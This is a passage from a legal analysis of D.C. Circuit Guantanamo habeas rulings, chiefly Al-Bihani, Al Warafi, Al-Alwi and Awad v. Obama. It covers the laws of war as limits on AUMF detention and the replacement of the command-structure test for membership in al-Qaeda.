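The court did not need this remark to reach its result, so it is dictum and does not bind later courts. It would make the government's task much easier, because reasonable belief is a weaker standard than the preponderance of the evidence, which the panel approved in the same opinion. The footnote also refers to "either" fact, so a visit to a guesthouse could be enough without any training. Brown gave no reasons beyond citing two pages of the official report on the September 11 attacks.

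A guesthouse visit is weak evidence on its own. Al-Bihani had told the military tribunal that he stayed at Taliban houses, and asked, "where was I supposed to stay in the streets?" Both recruits on their way to a camp and travellers with nowhere else to sleep may stay at such a house, so a court has to know who ran it, who could get in and what the detainee did next.

### Williams's narrower route

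Williams would have decided the case on Al-Bihani's own account. Al-Bihani admitted that he had cooked for the brigade and carried a brigade weapon near the front, and Williams thought this left him "sufficiently enmeshed" with the unit to be a lawful target and therefore a lawful prisoner. In Williams's view, the panel did not need to settle the burden of proof or the use of hearsay, because Al-Bihani would lose even if every disputed fact were resolved in his favor. This is a strong point, because the panel's rulings on those questions affect every other Guantanamo prisoner.

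He also doubted that "part of" and "support" were really separate questions for an informal armed group. He called both terms highly elastic and found it hard to imagine proof of membership that did not also prove significant support. But a person can support such a group without ever joining it, as a village baker might by selling bread to a unit.

Both opinions used the same acts, including Al-Bihani's cooking, as evidence that he was part of the brigade and that he supported it. *Al-Bihani* therefore gives little idea of what a court must find before it can treat a supporter as a member.

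Al-Bihani's lawyers cited the Red Cross guidance, under which a cook who feeds an armed group remains a civilian. Williams answered that the guidance was not law and could not outweigh the AUMF. He thought it would be "senseless" to let the President attack the brigade's fighters but not the armed people who enabled them to fight. The word "armed" matters because a man whose unit has issued him a rifle is a doubtful example of the civilian cook that the guidance describes.

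Because Williams relied on concessions, he was careful about what Al-Bihani had conceded. Brown had quoted Al-Bihani's brief as confirming that the brigade was "aided, or even, at times, commanded, by al-Qaeda members". Williams pointed out that she had left off the start of the clause. In the brief, the clause began with the words "whether it was", and the lawyers' main point was that the brigade concentrated on fighting the Northern Alliance. Williams is plainly right about the sentence, in which the lawyers were arguing that al-Qaeda's role made no difference even if the government was right about it.

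The mistake did not change the result. Leon had already found that Al-Bihani admitted serving under an al-Qaeda commander, and the majority relied on that finding as well as the brief. The "harbored" argument also did not require an al-Qaeda commander, because it was enough that the brigade defended the Taliban. But the mistake made the link between the brigade and al-Qaeda seem undisputed, when Al-Bihani's lawyers had not accepted it.

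Williams listed several other points that the majority had decided unnecessarily. He singled out a paragraph in which Brown denied that the international laws of war limit the President's powers under the AUMF, a position that went beyond what the government had argued.

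## Do the laws of war limit whom the President may detain?

In the short paragraph that Williams singled out, Brown, writing for the D.C. Circuit panel, observed that Al-Bihani's four arguments from the laws of war all assumed that those laws limit the President's powers under the AUMF. "This premise is mistaken," she wrote. Only Kavanaugh joined her in endorsing the paragraph. The government had argued that the laws of war do limit those powers, and within eight months seven of the two judges' colleagues called the discussion unnecessary.

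### The panel's three reasons

Brown's first reason was that Congress had not made the laws of war as a whole part of American law. She found no sign in the AUMF, or in the later statutes on detainees and military commissions, that Congress wanted those laws to limit the President. She added that even if Congress had enacted them earlier, it could still let the President exceed them. Finally, she wrote that the laws of war are "not a fixed code", and that it is often hard to tell when a custom among states has become law.

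These reasons are difficult to reconcile with *Hamdi*. O'Connor's plurality was interpreting the same statute, the AUMF, which doesn't mention the laws of war. It still relied on "longstanding law-of-war principles" to conclude that the statute allows detention "for the duration of the relevant conflict". Congress can override such principles, but that power isn't evidence that it did so. Brown's complaint about vagueness is fair for many of the rules that detainees cite, but much less so for the rule that captivity ends with the fighting, which the plurality called "clearly established".

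Citing *Hamdi*, Brown called the laws of war "helpful to courts when identifying the general set of war powers" in the AUMF, but she objected to using them to find the limits of those powers. In her view, a judge may consult the laws of war to conclude that the President can detain enemy fighters, but not to conclude that he can't detain a particular kind of person.

The government had not asked for this ruling. Since March 2009 it had told the courts that the laws of war inform its detention authority, and it said so again in its *Al-Bihani* brief. When Al-Bihani asked the full court to rehear his case, government lawyers wrote that the panel's statements did not "properly reflect the state of the law". They still opposed a rehearing because they thought he would lose either way.

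### Answers under the laws of war themselves

The panel thought so too. After denying that the laws of war limited the President, Brown explained why some of Al-Bihani's arguments would fail even if those laws did limit him.

| Al-Bihani's argument | Brown's answer under American law | Brown's answer under the laws of war |
|---|---|---|
| He was a civilian, so only a hostile act could justify detention | The military commission statutes reach members and supporters | She found his reading unpersuasive but did not say why |
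| The United States owed his brigade a chance to stay neutral | The AUMF covers organizations that harboured al-Qaeda | Only states have that right |
| The war in which he was captured had ended | The President and Congress decide when a war ends | Captors must release prisoners only when the fighting stops |
| The government denied him prisoner-of-war status | No statute makes detention depend on that status | None; she assumed that he might qualify |

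Al-Bihani based his neutrality argument on the rules of co-belligerency, the relationship between parties that fight a common enemy. He cited authorities suggesting that a state may not attack its ally's enemies for that reason alone, and the Northern Alliance became an American partner only after September 11. Brown answered that only states have such rights. This seems correct but a little convenient, because the government justified holding al-Qaeda and Taliban fighters by comparing them to soldiers in a conventional war, and the comparison did not apply here when it would have helped one of them.

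Al-Bihani argued that he had been caught up in a war between two states that ended when the Taliban lost power. He suggested several possible end dates, including the day Afghans set up an interim authority and the day they elected Hamid Karzai president. Brown pointed out that 34,800 American troops were in Afghanistan in October 2009, with many more on the way. She reasoned that if toppling a government ended a war, the winning side would have to free captured fighters just when the new government was most vulnerable to them.

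Brown also had a good argument from the text of the Third Geneva Convention, which covers prisoners of war. Article 118 requires their release after "the cessation of active hostilities". Elsewhere the treaty refers to a "conflict" or a "state of war", so she inferred that "active hostilities" means physical fighting, whatever the formal status of the war. A change of government in Kabul did not stop the fighting. Al-Bihani replied that the later insurgency was a different war from the one in which he was captured, but Brown thought the treaty drew no such distinction.

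This reading gives the government a power but also limits it, because the government must release prisoners when the fighting stops. But Brown declined to rest her decision on the treaty. She held that the end of hostilities is a political question on which courts defer to the President, at least until Congress declares the war over. She relied on *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's position that the war with Germany continued after Germany had surrendered. In that case the President had proclaimed that the war continued. Al-Bihani noted that no President had done so for Afghanistan, and Brown answered that none needed to. The President, who holds the prisoner, therefore has a large say in when the detention must end.

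Al-Bihani's last argument was that the government had "unclean hands" and so could not rely on a power to detain him while denying him the status that the Geneva Conventions gave him. The panel found no authority for this except a passage in Souter's partial dissent in *Hamdi*. It also relied on section 5(a) of the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which bars prisoners from using the Geneva Conventions "as a source of rights" in habeas cases. The argument's more basic weakness was that prisoner-of-war status would have entitled Al-Bihani to better treatment but not to release, because a captor may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end.

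### One sentence from seven judges

On August 31, 2010, the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case en banc, and none of its nine active judges dissented. The seven who had not sat on the panel explained in one sentence that they declined to decide what role the laws of war play in reading the AUMF, because the panel's discussion of that question was "not necessary to the disposition of the merits".

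Brown called this statement "cryptic" and denied that it weakened her opinion. Under a 1924 Supreme Court precedent, when a court gives two reasons for a decision and either would be enough, both bind later courts and neither is dictum. In her view, the panel had ruled against Al-Bihani both because the laws of war did not limit the AUMF and because he would have lost even if they had.

A contributor to the law blog Balkinization, who had co-written a brief urging the court to rehear the case, thought the seven judges had turned the panel's holding into dictum without granting a rehearing. A reader disagreed, replying that the judges had only explained why this case did not need one. Georgetown Law's *overview of today’s opinions in al-Bihani v. Obama* calls the seven-judge statement the "most important takeaway" from the decision because it portrays the disputed passage as dicta.

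Brown and the blog's reader have the stronger technical argument. A court that declines to rehear a case leaves the panel's judgment unchanged, and Brown had written that she was deciding under American law, with international law as a fallback. But the seven judges were a large majority of the court, and a later panel could cite their statement as a reason not to follow the paragraph. Either way, the judgment against Al-Bihani stood, as did the panel's rulings that he could not invoke the Geneva Conventions and that courts should defer to the President's view of when the war ends.

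### Kavanaugh on *Erie*

Kavanaugh wrote 87 pages defending the panel's paragraph. He asked whether international law is automatically part of American law and, if it isn't, whether Congress wrote it into the AUMF as a limit on the President.

He answered the first with *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, a 1938 Supreme Court decision. Before *Erie*, federal judges applied general common law, rules that no particular legislature had made and that judges thought they could discover by reasoning and by studying custom. They treated the customs of nations as part of this law. *Erie* ended general common law in the federal courts. Since then, federal judges have had to trace any rule they enforce to an American lawmaker.

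Kavanaugh therefore argued that courts cannot enforce a custom among nations against the President until someone with lawmaking power adopts it. Congress can do so by statute, or an agency by a regulation that a statute authorises. The President and the Senate can also make a "self-executing" treaty, which takes effect as domestic law without further legislation. He thought that the Geneva Conventions were not self-executing because the states that joined them "undertake to respect" them, and in 2008 the Supreme Court had read similar words in the United Nations Charter as a promise of future action. Even if the Conventions were self-executing, he argued, section 5(a) had removed whatever force they had in habeas cases.

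Williams was prepared to assume that all of this was correct. But which rules judges may enforce doesn't determine which sources they may use to interpret a statute. In *Hamdi*, decided 66 years after *Erie*, O'Connor's plurality opinion cited the Geneva and Hague conventions without asking whether Congress had enacted them. She used them to work out what Congress had meant by "necessary and appropriate force", rather than enforcing them as if they were statutes.

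### The *Charming Betsy* rule

Kavanaugh's second question was about a rule for reading statutes, named after the 1804 Supreme Court case *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy*. When a statute is ambiguous, a court should, if it fairly can, choose a meaning that does not conflict with international law. Relying on this rule, Al-Bihani and his supporters argued that the AUMF is ambiguous about whom the President may detain, so judges should read it to exclude anyone whom the laws of war protect from detention.

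Kavanaugh gave three replies, each narrower than the one before:

1. After *Erie*, courts should not use the rule to bring in international law that Congress has chosen not to enact. The Supreme Court's later uses of it mostly support a different presumption, that American statutes do not apply abroad.
2. Courts should not use the rule against the President. It exists to stop judges from starting a diplomatic quarrel by accident, and when the President acts, judges can presume that he has already weighed the diplomatic cost.
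3. Courts have never used the rule to narrow an authorisation for war, and they have traditionally left the President to resolve ambiguities in such laws.

Only the last of these was needed in *Al-Bihani*, and it is the easiest to accept. Kavanaugh was also right that O'Connor's plurality opinion in *Hamdi* never cited *Charming Betsy*. But O'Connor consulted the laws of war without relying on that rule, so the missing citation proves little about whether other judges may do the same.

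Brown thought that the rule did not apply because the phrase "necessary and appropriate" is broad but not ambiguous. She pointed to a 2005 United Nations Security Council resolution that asks states to take measures that are "necessary and appropriate and in accordance with their obligations under international law". If the first three words already meant "lawful", she argued, the rest would be unnecessary. This argument is clever, but drafters often spell out what they also take for granted. Congress voted on the AUMF three days after the attacks, and its members probably did not parse the phrase so closely.

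### War powers and the silence of Congress

Kavanaugh also looked for direct evidence of Congress's intent in the debates on the AUMF. Several members insisted that the President would have to obey the Constitution and American statutes. Only one, Representative Clayton of North Carolina, hoped that military action would be "in accordance with international laws". Kavanaugh read her remark as a wish that Congress would work with the President, rather than a limit that courts could enforce. He also listed the many American laws that regulate war, including the military's criminal code and a war crimes statute. Because Congress knows how to restrict a President in wartime, he saw no reason to infer restrictions it had not written.

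Finally, he argued that the President might not need the AUMF. Article II of the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and in 1998 President Bill Clinton relied on that power alone when he bombed suspected al-Qaeda targets in Afghanistan and Sudan. Kavanaugh reasoned that if a President may kill members of al-Qaeda without asking Congress, he may surely detain them. The *Hamdi* plurality had expressly left this question open. The argument could not help the government in 2010, because the Obama administration had stopped relying on Article II in the Guantanamo cases. Kavanaugh accepted that the prisoners would therefore go free if the AUMF did not authorise their detention.

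He still had to interpret *Hamdi* itself. He thought that O'Connor had mentioned the laws of war only to confirm that detention is a normal part of fighting. If she had meant to make every authorisation for war subject to international law, he reasoned, she would surely have said so openly, and nobody had briefed the point. This argument has some force, because the plurality upheld the government's power to detain and never had to hold that the laws of war barred a President from detaining someone. But O'Connor had just written that the AUMF does not authorise indefinite detention for interrogation, and in the next sentence she tied the length of detention to the length of the conflict. Because she was setting limits there, it is hard to read the passage as being only about what the President may do.

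### Williams and the "one-way ratchet"

Williams agreed that judges should not enforce unenacted international law against the President, but he defended the more limited practice of using it as evidence of what a statute's words mean. Judges routinely consult dictionaries and committee reports, which Congress has not enacted either. Much of the vocabulary of war comes from international practice because war usually involves more than one country, so a judge has good reason to look there to learn what "force" includes.

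Williams doubted that any member of Congress who voted for "necessary and appropriate force" thought he was approving everything that armies have ever done, citing the massacres at Nanking and My Lai. Brown called this a "grotesque non sequitur". Kavanaugh answered more calmly that American criminal law already forbids such things. That answers the point about massacres, but Williams had also observed that domestic law may give little guidance on questions that armies have dealt with for centuries. The *Hamdi* plurality had faced two such questions, whom a state may hold in wartime and for how long.

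Williams's best point was that the panel's position was asymmetric. Kavanaugh conceded that it would be "quite odd" if Congress had not meant to authorise at least what the laws of war permit. He was therefore willing to let those laws add to the President's powers but not reduce them. Williams called this a "one-way ratchet" and thought it illogical. He argued that if judges learn from the laws of war that the AUMF includes a power to detain, they should also be able to learn from those laws what that power consists of.

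Jack Goldsmith's *Reflections on Al-Bihani*, published on Lawfare, illustrates the problem with an example. Goldsmith, whose 2005 article with Curtis Bradley both Kavanaugh and Williams had quoted, asked what would stop a President from keeping an enemy fighter after the war ended. He knew of no American statute that would. The AUMF has no expiry date, and its stated purpose is to prevent future terrorism, which a dangerous man might commit long after the fighting ends. Yet everyone agrees that the power to detain ends with the war, and the obvious source of that limit is the law-of-war rule that O'Connor cited.

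Kavanaugh thought that no such source was necessary, because an authorisation for war obviously lasts only as long as the war. That reading is more natural for a declaration of war against Japan than for a statute that permits force against certain organizations to prevent future attacks. Goldsmith's explanation is better, and it does not require the sweeping view of international law that Brown and Kavanaugh feared. In his account, the laws of war limit what Congress granted, and a President who wants to go further has to rely on his own constitutional powers. He did not claim that the laws of war forbid the President to do anything.

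### How little the disagreement changed

Detainees would have gained very little even if the full court had adopted Williams's approach. He would have given "great weight" to the President's interpretation of the AUMF and ruled out only conduct clearly beyond the meaning of its words. He also warned against turning disputed claims about international law into "iron constraints". In *Reflections on Al-Bihani -- Part II*, Goldsmith (2010) called the panel's original paragraph "analytically weak". But he expected most and probably all of the rules in the detainees' briefs to fail once judges asked whether nations agreed on them.

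This caution matters a great deal for the meaning of "part of", because the laws of war are unsettled on that point. Kavanaugh gave a recent example. In March 2010 the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, asserted that people who are part of al-Qaeda or the Taliban are lawful targets. Two months later Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, replied that membership was not enough and that the United States had to show direct participation in hostilities. Their dispute was about killing, but it resembles the one between the government and the detainees over who counts as a fighter. The rule that detention ends with the fighting is much firmer than any rule on membership, which is why Goldsmith chose it as his example.

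The judges disagreed about the government's position. Brown and Williams read its response as conceding outright that international law limits the AUMF. Kavanaugh pointed to a footnote in which the government asked courts to give "substantial deference" to the political branches whenever the laws of war were unclear or did not fit this conflict. Since the laws of war are often unclear and this conflict was unusual, he thought the government had used the footnote to withdraw most of what it conceded in the main text. If he was right, the government's position and his own would produce the same result in most cases.

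### The medic without an armlet

A later case tested the effect of a law-of-war rule that the United States had put into its own regulations. Mukhtar Al Warafi, a Yemeni, worked at a clinic in Afghanistan. The trial court found that he was probably part of the Taliban. He argued that even if he was, he had served only as a medic. Article 24 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to a war to respect and protect an army's full-time medical staff. Under Article 28, a captor may keep them only as far as the health, spiritual needs and number of its prisoners require. In *Warafi v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit agreed that he was probably part of the Taliban but sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether he was permanently and exclusively a medic.

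Section 5(a) bars detainees from invoking the Geneva Conventions, but a US Army regulation on prisoners, known as 190-8, repeats the protection for medics. In *Al Warafi v. Obama* (2013), Judge David Sentelle held that the regulation is American law, and that a detainee may rely on it where it explicitly entitles him to release. He wrote that because the regulation incorporates parts of the Convention, the court "may and must" interpret those parts. Brown and Kavanaugh joined his opinion, and Kavanaugh had already included the regulation among the domestic laws of war in 2010.

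So a rule that began in the laws of war can limit whom the President may detain, even when the person is "part of" the Taliban. Al Warafi lost because he could not prove that he qualified. Under the Convention, medics wear an armlet stamped by the military authority and carry an identity card with a photograph, and he had neither. Sentelle treated these as the only acceptable proof, leaving open only the case of a man who had received them and then lost them.

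This contrasts strangely with how judges decide who belongs to the enemy. Brown had been willing to infer Al-Bihani's membership from his actions, but in *Al Warafi* she wrote separately to praise the "bright-line test" for medics and to reject a functional one. The burden of proof also differs, since the government has to prove that a man was part of the Taliban, while he has to prove that he was a medic. As a result, if a group issues no identity cards, the United States may detain its members and does not have to release its medics.

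*Why Can't US Courts Understand IHL?* (Opinio Juris, 2014) argued that Sentelle's rule misread the treaty, because the official commentary on Article 24 rules out identification as a minimum standard. (IHL, or international humanitarian law, is another name for the laws of war.) The commentary that Sentelle quoted seems to support this argument. It calls for medics to receive "the means of proving their identity", which suggests that a card is evidence of a medic's status, not the source of it. Still, the wording on armlets and cards is mandatory, and there was other evidence against Al Warafi. The trial judge had found that he held a combat post before he worked at the clinic and that he had a weapon when he was captured.

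In August 2013, the full court refused to rehear Al Warafi's case (Wakeman, *Al Warafi's En Banc Rehearing Denied*, 2013). The Supreme Court also turned him down, according to Courthouse News.

### Can a war last too long?

O'Connor had warned in *Hamdi* that the usual understanding of wartime detention "may unravel" if this conflict proved entirely unlike earlier ones. Moath al-Alwi, another Yemeni, asked the courts to find that it had unraveled. He had stayed in Taliban guesthouses, trained at a Taliban-linked camp, and joined a combat unit under an al-Qaeda official. When he filed a second habeas petition in 2015, he had been in custody for more than thirteen years. He did not dispute that his detention was initially lawful but argued that the authority for it had expired.

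He mainly argued that the traditional rules could not justify holding him because the war's length, geographic spread and number of groups involved made it too different from the wars on which those rules were based. Alternatively, he argued that the war in which he was captured had ended. In 2014, President Obama had announced the end of Operation Enduring Freedom, the original campaign in Afghanistan, and under a security agreement with the Afghan government, American forces would not conduct combat operations there.

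Judge Karen Henderson (2018), in *Al-Alwi v. Trump*, rejected both arguments for a unanimous panel. She wrote that O'Connor had raised only the possibility that detention authority might unravel, and that al-Alwi had not identified any rule of international law that ends detention before a long war is over. Nor had he proposed a cutoff of his own. Asking him for a law-of-war rule seems slightly unfair, since he was arguing that the laws of war did not fit this conflict, but he did need to offer the court some other limit.

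Her approach is hard to reconcile with the idea that the laws of war are irrelevant to the limits of the President's power, since she would then have had no reason to ask whether they contained a rule in al-Alwi's favour. She and the other two judges had signed the seven-judge statement in 2010, and although she cited *Al-Bihani* several times, she never cited its disputed paragraph. She did not reject the paragraph either. Because al-Alwi had found no rule that helped him, she did not have to decide whether one would have bound the President.

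She could also rely on a newer statute, the annual defence law of December 2011, in which Congress affirmed that the President may detain people "under the law of war without trial until the end of the hostilities" that the AUMF authorises. This weakens Brown's claim that Congress had given no sign that it wanted the laws of war to matter. The phrase may only identify a type of detention, without importing every rule that goes with it, but it does set a statutory end point for detention.

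Some descriptions of that end point sound stricter than others. In *Al-Alwi v. Trump* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted *Hamdi* for the principle that "detention may last no longer than active hostilities". On appeal, Henderson cited the same passage for the principle that detention may continue during active hostilities. Both are true, but Henderson presented as a permission what O'Connor had stated as a limit.

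Henderson followed *Ludecke* on whether the war was over and deferred to the President, who had told Congress that hostilities continued. She also checked the evidence. American aircraft had released 847 weapons in Afghanistan in 2015, an admiral had described nearly continuous fighting with the Taliban, and al-Alwi's own lawyer conceded that there was still "a shooting war". Renaming the operation did not make it a new war, and the security agreement allowed counter-terrorism missions. The court therefore did not have to decide what it would do if a President claimed that a war was continuing and the evidence showed otherwise. The panel also declined to consider whether such long detention violates due process, because al-Alwi had not raised the point in the trial court.

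When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2019, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that al-Alwi faced a real prospect of spending "the rest of his life in detention" because of his status a generation earlier. He noted that the conflict might by then differ substantially from the one Congress had expected in 2001.

American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021, so the evidence in al-Alwi's case is out of date. On Henderson's reasoning, their departure would not free every prisoner, because the AUMF also covers the conflict with al-Qaeda, and courts defer to the President on whether that conflict continues. But a man the government holds only as a Taliban member has a stronger argument than al-Alwi had in 2018, when his lawyer had to concede that the shooting had not stopped.

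## How did Awad and Bensayah replace the command-structure test?

The laws of war contain no settled rule on who belongs to a group like al-Qaeda, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide for itself what made a man "part of" it. In *Al-Bihani*, the court could leave much of that question open because the detainee, a cook, had plainly taken orders. In June 2010, two other panels considered the cases of Adham Awad and Belkacem Bensayah, who had taken orders from nobody, as far as the published evidence shows. Awad lost his case, and Bensayah won a new hearing. After those rulings, the government no longer had to prove that a detainee belonged to a command structure.

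The trial judges had already begun to disagree about what that test required. According to Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0*, a 2012 update of the study by Wittes and colleagues, Judge Hogan saw no real difference between Walton's version and Bates's, while Judge Kessler saw one and preferred Walton's. Judge Ricardo Urbina was stricter than either, suggesting that a nominal place in the chain of command was not enough and that the government had to show that a man had actually obeyed specific orders.

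### The siege of Mirwais Hospital

Awad, a Yemeni aged about 19, arrived in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in mid-September 2001. That autumn he was severely injured in an air raid and lost his right leg. On or about December 7, around nine wounded al-Qaeda fighters entered the city's Mirwais Hospital, barricaded themselves on the second floor and threatened to kill everyone in the building. Afghan and allied forces besieged them for almost two months, while the rest of the hospital kept treating patients.

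According to Chief Judge Sentelle's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Adham Awad v. Barack Obama* (2010), only two people came out of the barricaded area alive. Afghan forces tricked Majeed al Joudi into leaving, and a few days later the fighters handed over Awad. One fighter died from his own grenade while trying to escape in early January, and Afghan and allied forces killed the rest at the end of the month.

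In *Awad v. Obama*, the trial judge, James Robertson (2009), heard two very different explanations of how Awad came to be there. The government said that Awad set out for jihad soon after September 11 and trained at Tarnak Farms, an al-Qaeda camp outside Kandahar. According to the government, an American air strike near the airport then injured him and a group of other fighters, and they went to the hospital together and barricaded themselves in. In this version, his comrades gave him up only because they could not care for him.

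In an affidavit he never signed, Awad said that he had gone to visit another Muslim country for a few months and that in early November a bomb knocked him unconscious as he walked through a market. He said he woke up in the hospital without part of his leg and spent the following weeks heavily medicated and barely able to sit up. He told an interrogator that he was at first on the first floor and only later on the second, "where there were other Arabs whom he did not know". By the time of the appeal, he no longer contested that he had come to Afghanistan to fight, but he maintained that he had never managed to join anyone.

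Robertson ruled for the government in August 2009, although he rejected much of its story. The only sign that Awad had trained at Tarnak Farms was an undated list of names, and even the government's translator said it was only "possibly" a list of trainees. Robertson gave no weight to the inconsistent account of a man who claimed to have led the group that took Awad into custody. He also found that Awad was injured on November 1 or 2, about a month before the fighters reached the hospital. The government's lawyers said the date was a typing error for December 2, which Robertson called a "convenient explanation".

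Without the training or the shared journey to the hospital, the government's account included little more than the barricade. Robertson called the case against Awad "gossamer thin" and wrote that the evidence had "very little weight". But the overlap between several lists of names persuaded him that Awad had more likely than not known the fighters and "joined them in the barricade", and so had been part of al-Qaeda "for some period of time".

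### What the evidence showed

On June 2, 2010, the D.C. Circuit upheld this ruling. Sentelle, joined by Judges Merrick Garland and Laurence Silberman, insisted on considering the evidence as a whole rather than piece by piece, though he did comment on some pieces separately.

| Evidence | What it suggested | How the appeals court treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Awad's statements to interrogators that he had come to train and fight | He intended to join the war | The government conceded that intent is not enough by itself; the court found it "compelling" alongside matching conduct |
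| His lawyers' concession that "the insurgents" had surrendered him | He was behind the barricade | The court called it incriminating, given the other evidence about the siege |
| Al Joudi's description of the eight fighters he had seen, including an amputee called "Abu Wakaas" | Someone in the room counted Awad among the fighters | The court accepted it because other documents contained the same names |
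| The list from Tarnak Farms, with the name "Abu Waqas" on it twice, once crossed out | Al-Qaeda had some record of him | It did not prove training, and a name on such documents "may not, by itself, be adequate" |
| Another document, blacked out in the published opinions | Its names overlapped with those on the other lists | It supported al Joudi's account |
| American newspaper reports from December 2001 | The fighters regarded the man they handed over as a friend | The court accepted them because the reporters had no reason to lie |

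"Abu Waqas" is a *kunya*, a traditional honorific that al-Qaeda members also used as an alias. Awad denied that the name was his, but Robertson did not believe him, because Awad had once told interrogators that his name was "Waqqas Adham". Five of the names that al Joudi supplied, including "Abu Waqas", also appeared on the Tarnak Farms list.

Neither intent nor a name on a list would be enough alone, because many men who set out for a war never reach it, and nobody knew what the Tarnak Farms list was for. The combined evidence is harder to explain away. Awad had come to Kandahar to fight, his alias appeared in al-Qaeda documents near those of men in the hospital, and he emerged from the floor those men were holding. As they gave him up, they said, "He is our friend, but we cannot take care of him", according to a witness quoted at the time by a reporter for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*.

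Some of Sentelle's inferences are weaker than he made them seem. He reasoned that the fighters could not have surrendered Awad unless he was behind the barricade with them, because otherwise he "could simply have left". The surrender does suggest that Awad was behind the barricade, but it shows only where he was. He had just lost a leg and could not simply have left, whichever side he was on. If armed men had taken over the ward where he lay, he would still have been behind the barricade, and they would still have had to hand him over.

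Whether Awad was a fighter or a trapped patient therefore depended a good deal on al Joudi's statements. Al Joudi denied belonging to al-Qaeda. He told interrogators that he had been working for a charity when a car hit him, and that he had woken up in the same hospital room as the fighters, who told him they had also been in a car wreck. The interrogators did not believe this account, which resembled Awad's, but the government relied on what he said about everyone else.

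Awad's lawyers objected that a witness who lies about one subject should not be trusted on another. Sentelle answered that courts routinely tell jurors they may believe part of what a witness says, and that al Joudi had a motive to lie about himself but not about the others. That is a fair point, but a prisoner who wants to seem helpful may well have a motive to name other people. Al Joudi also described Abu Wakaas as 28, about nine years older than Awad, a difference that Sentelle's published opinion does not address. But the amputated right leg makes it unlikely that al Joudi meant somebody else.

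Sentelle thought it did not matter when Awad had reached the hospital. The government claimed that he joined the fighters after they had taken over the second floor, which could be true whether he had been a patient for "a month, a week, or a day". This is logically correct, but the date does affect how likely it is that he joined them, because a man who arrives with a group of fighters is more likely to be one of them than a man who was already there when they came.

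Robertson, the trial judge, had found the evidence gossamer thin, but on appeal Sentelle called it "so strong" that he did not need to decide how much deference he owed Robertson. Their conclusions are compatible, because under the preponderance standard even thin evidence is enough if it outweighs the other side's, and Awad had offered no testimony or signed statement. The difference in tone still matters because later panels follow the D.C. Circuit's opinions, not those of trial judges. A panel that reads *Awad* will therefore find a strong case for detention, even though the trial judge thought the evidence only just sufficient.

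### Necessary and sufficient proof

Awad also argued that, even if he was part of al-Qaeda, the trial court had never found that he was part of its "command structure". This argument had some basis in the ruling under appeal. Robertson had expressly adopted Bates's command-structure test, but the published parts of his opinion contain no finding that Awad had taken an order from anyone. There was no evidence of who was in charge on the second floor, or of what Awad, a badly injured teenager, might have been told to do there.

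Sentelle answered that the AUMF did not require such a finding, and he distinguished between "what is necessary and what is sufficient". Proof that a man was in al-Qaeda's command structure is sufficient to show that he was part of al-Qaeda, but it is not necessary, because the government may prove this in other ways. A trial judge who finds no evidence of orders must therefore consider all the other evidence before ruling for the detainee.

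One of his two reasons was that the AUMF never mentions a command structure. This proves little, because the AUMF does not contain the words "part of" either. Judges had supplied both phrases to explain how a statute about "organizations" applies to individuals, and the absence of both from the text is no reason to keep one and discard the other.

Sentelle's other reason was an example. If American forces in Afghanistan captured a group of men who had been shooting at them and who identified themselves as members of al-Qaeda, he wrote, it would be "immaterial" whether the men were part of the command structure. The example is persuasive and exposes a weakness in the older test. A court might not know who had sent the men or who commanded them, but it would be absurd to release them because of that. Walton and Bates would probably have inferred from the shooting that somebody had given orders,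 but if the shooting were enough to meet the command-structure requirement, the requirement would add nothing.

The example is also about as easy as such a case can be, because the imaginary prisoners have fought and have admitted their membership. The government could have held them even under the detainees' own narrow definition. Awad had denied being a member, and nobody had shown that he fired a weapon or even held one. The government did not contest his claim that he was unarmed when he was captured. The example proves that orders are not always required, but it does not show how much less than fighting and admitting membership would be enough.

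Sentelle wrote for the court that Awad became part of al-Qaeda "by joining the al Qaeda fighters behind the barricade", and that they treated him as "one of their own". This suggests that both Awad's purpose and his acceptance by the group mattered. Either would be weak without the other, since neither a volunteer whom the fighters turned away nor a patient whom they befriended has joined them. Sentelle did not state this as a rule, but it is the most natural explanation of why Awad lost.

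The judge also set no minimum period of membership. The fighters took over the hospital floor around December 7 and gave Awad up at the end of the month, so on the court's findings he belonged to al-Qaeda for about three weeks at most, all of which he spent recovering from an amputation.

### No finding of future danger

Awad also argued that the government should have to show that he would be dangerous if released. Another trial judge, Ellen Huvelle, had accepted a version of this argument in April 2009 in *Basardh v. Obama*. She reasoned that the AUMF allows detention only as necessary to keep a man from rejoining the battle.

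Robertson acknowledged the power of her reasoning but declined to follow it. He noted that Awad was barely literate and had spent more than seven of his 26 years in American custody. He thought it "ludicrous" to regard him as a threat, but wrote that the question was "not for me to decide".

The appeals court agreed that a detainee's dangerousness was not for a judge to decide. Sentelle wrote that, under *Al-Bihani*, the power to detain depends on whether hostilities continue, not on the threat an individual would pose if released, so dangerousness is "not at issue" in these cases. The government may consider it when choosing whom to send home, but a prisoner cannot win a habeas case by showing that he is harmless.

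In an ordinary war, an army does not hold a hearing on whether each captured soldier would fight again. It presumes that a soldier who goes home will return to his unit, because his country can order him to. That presumption is much weaker for someone like Awad, who belonged to no army and whose only known comrades died in the hospital a few weeks after they gave him up.

The ruling makes the meaning of "part of" more important. If a judge had to find both membership and danger, a loose definition of membership would do less harm, because a marginal member who threatened nobody would still go free. After *Awad*, a court considers only membership, and a man who was briefly and barely a member can be detained for as long as a senior commander.

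### From Sarajevo to Guantanamo

Bensayah was arrested far from any battlefield. He was an Algerian living in Bosnia, where the police detained him on immigration charges in late 2001. They suspected him and five other Algerians of plotting to attack the American embassy in Sarajevo. After three months, investigators had not found enough evidence to keep holding the men, and a Bosnian court ordered their release. The authorities handed them to the United States instead, and they arrived in Guantanamo in January 2002.

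These six men were the petitioners who won the right to habeas corpus in *Boumediene v. Bush*. When their cases went back to Judge Leon in 2008, the government no longer relied on the embassy plot. It instead alleged that all six had planned to travel to Afghanistan to fight American forces, and that Bensayah was also an al-Qaeda "facilitator" who recruited fighters and helped them get there (Georgetown Law, *Judge Leon's written opinion in Boumediene v. Bush (D.D.C. Nov. 20, 2008)*, 2008).

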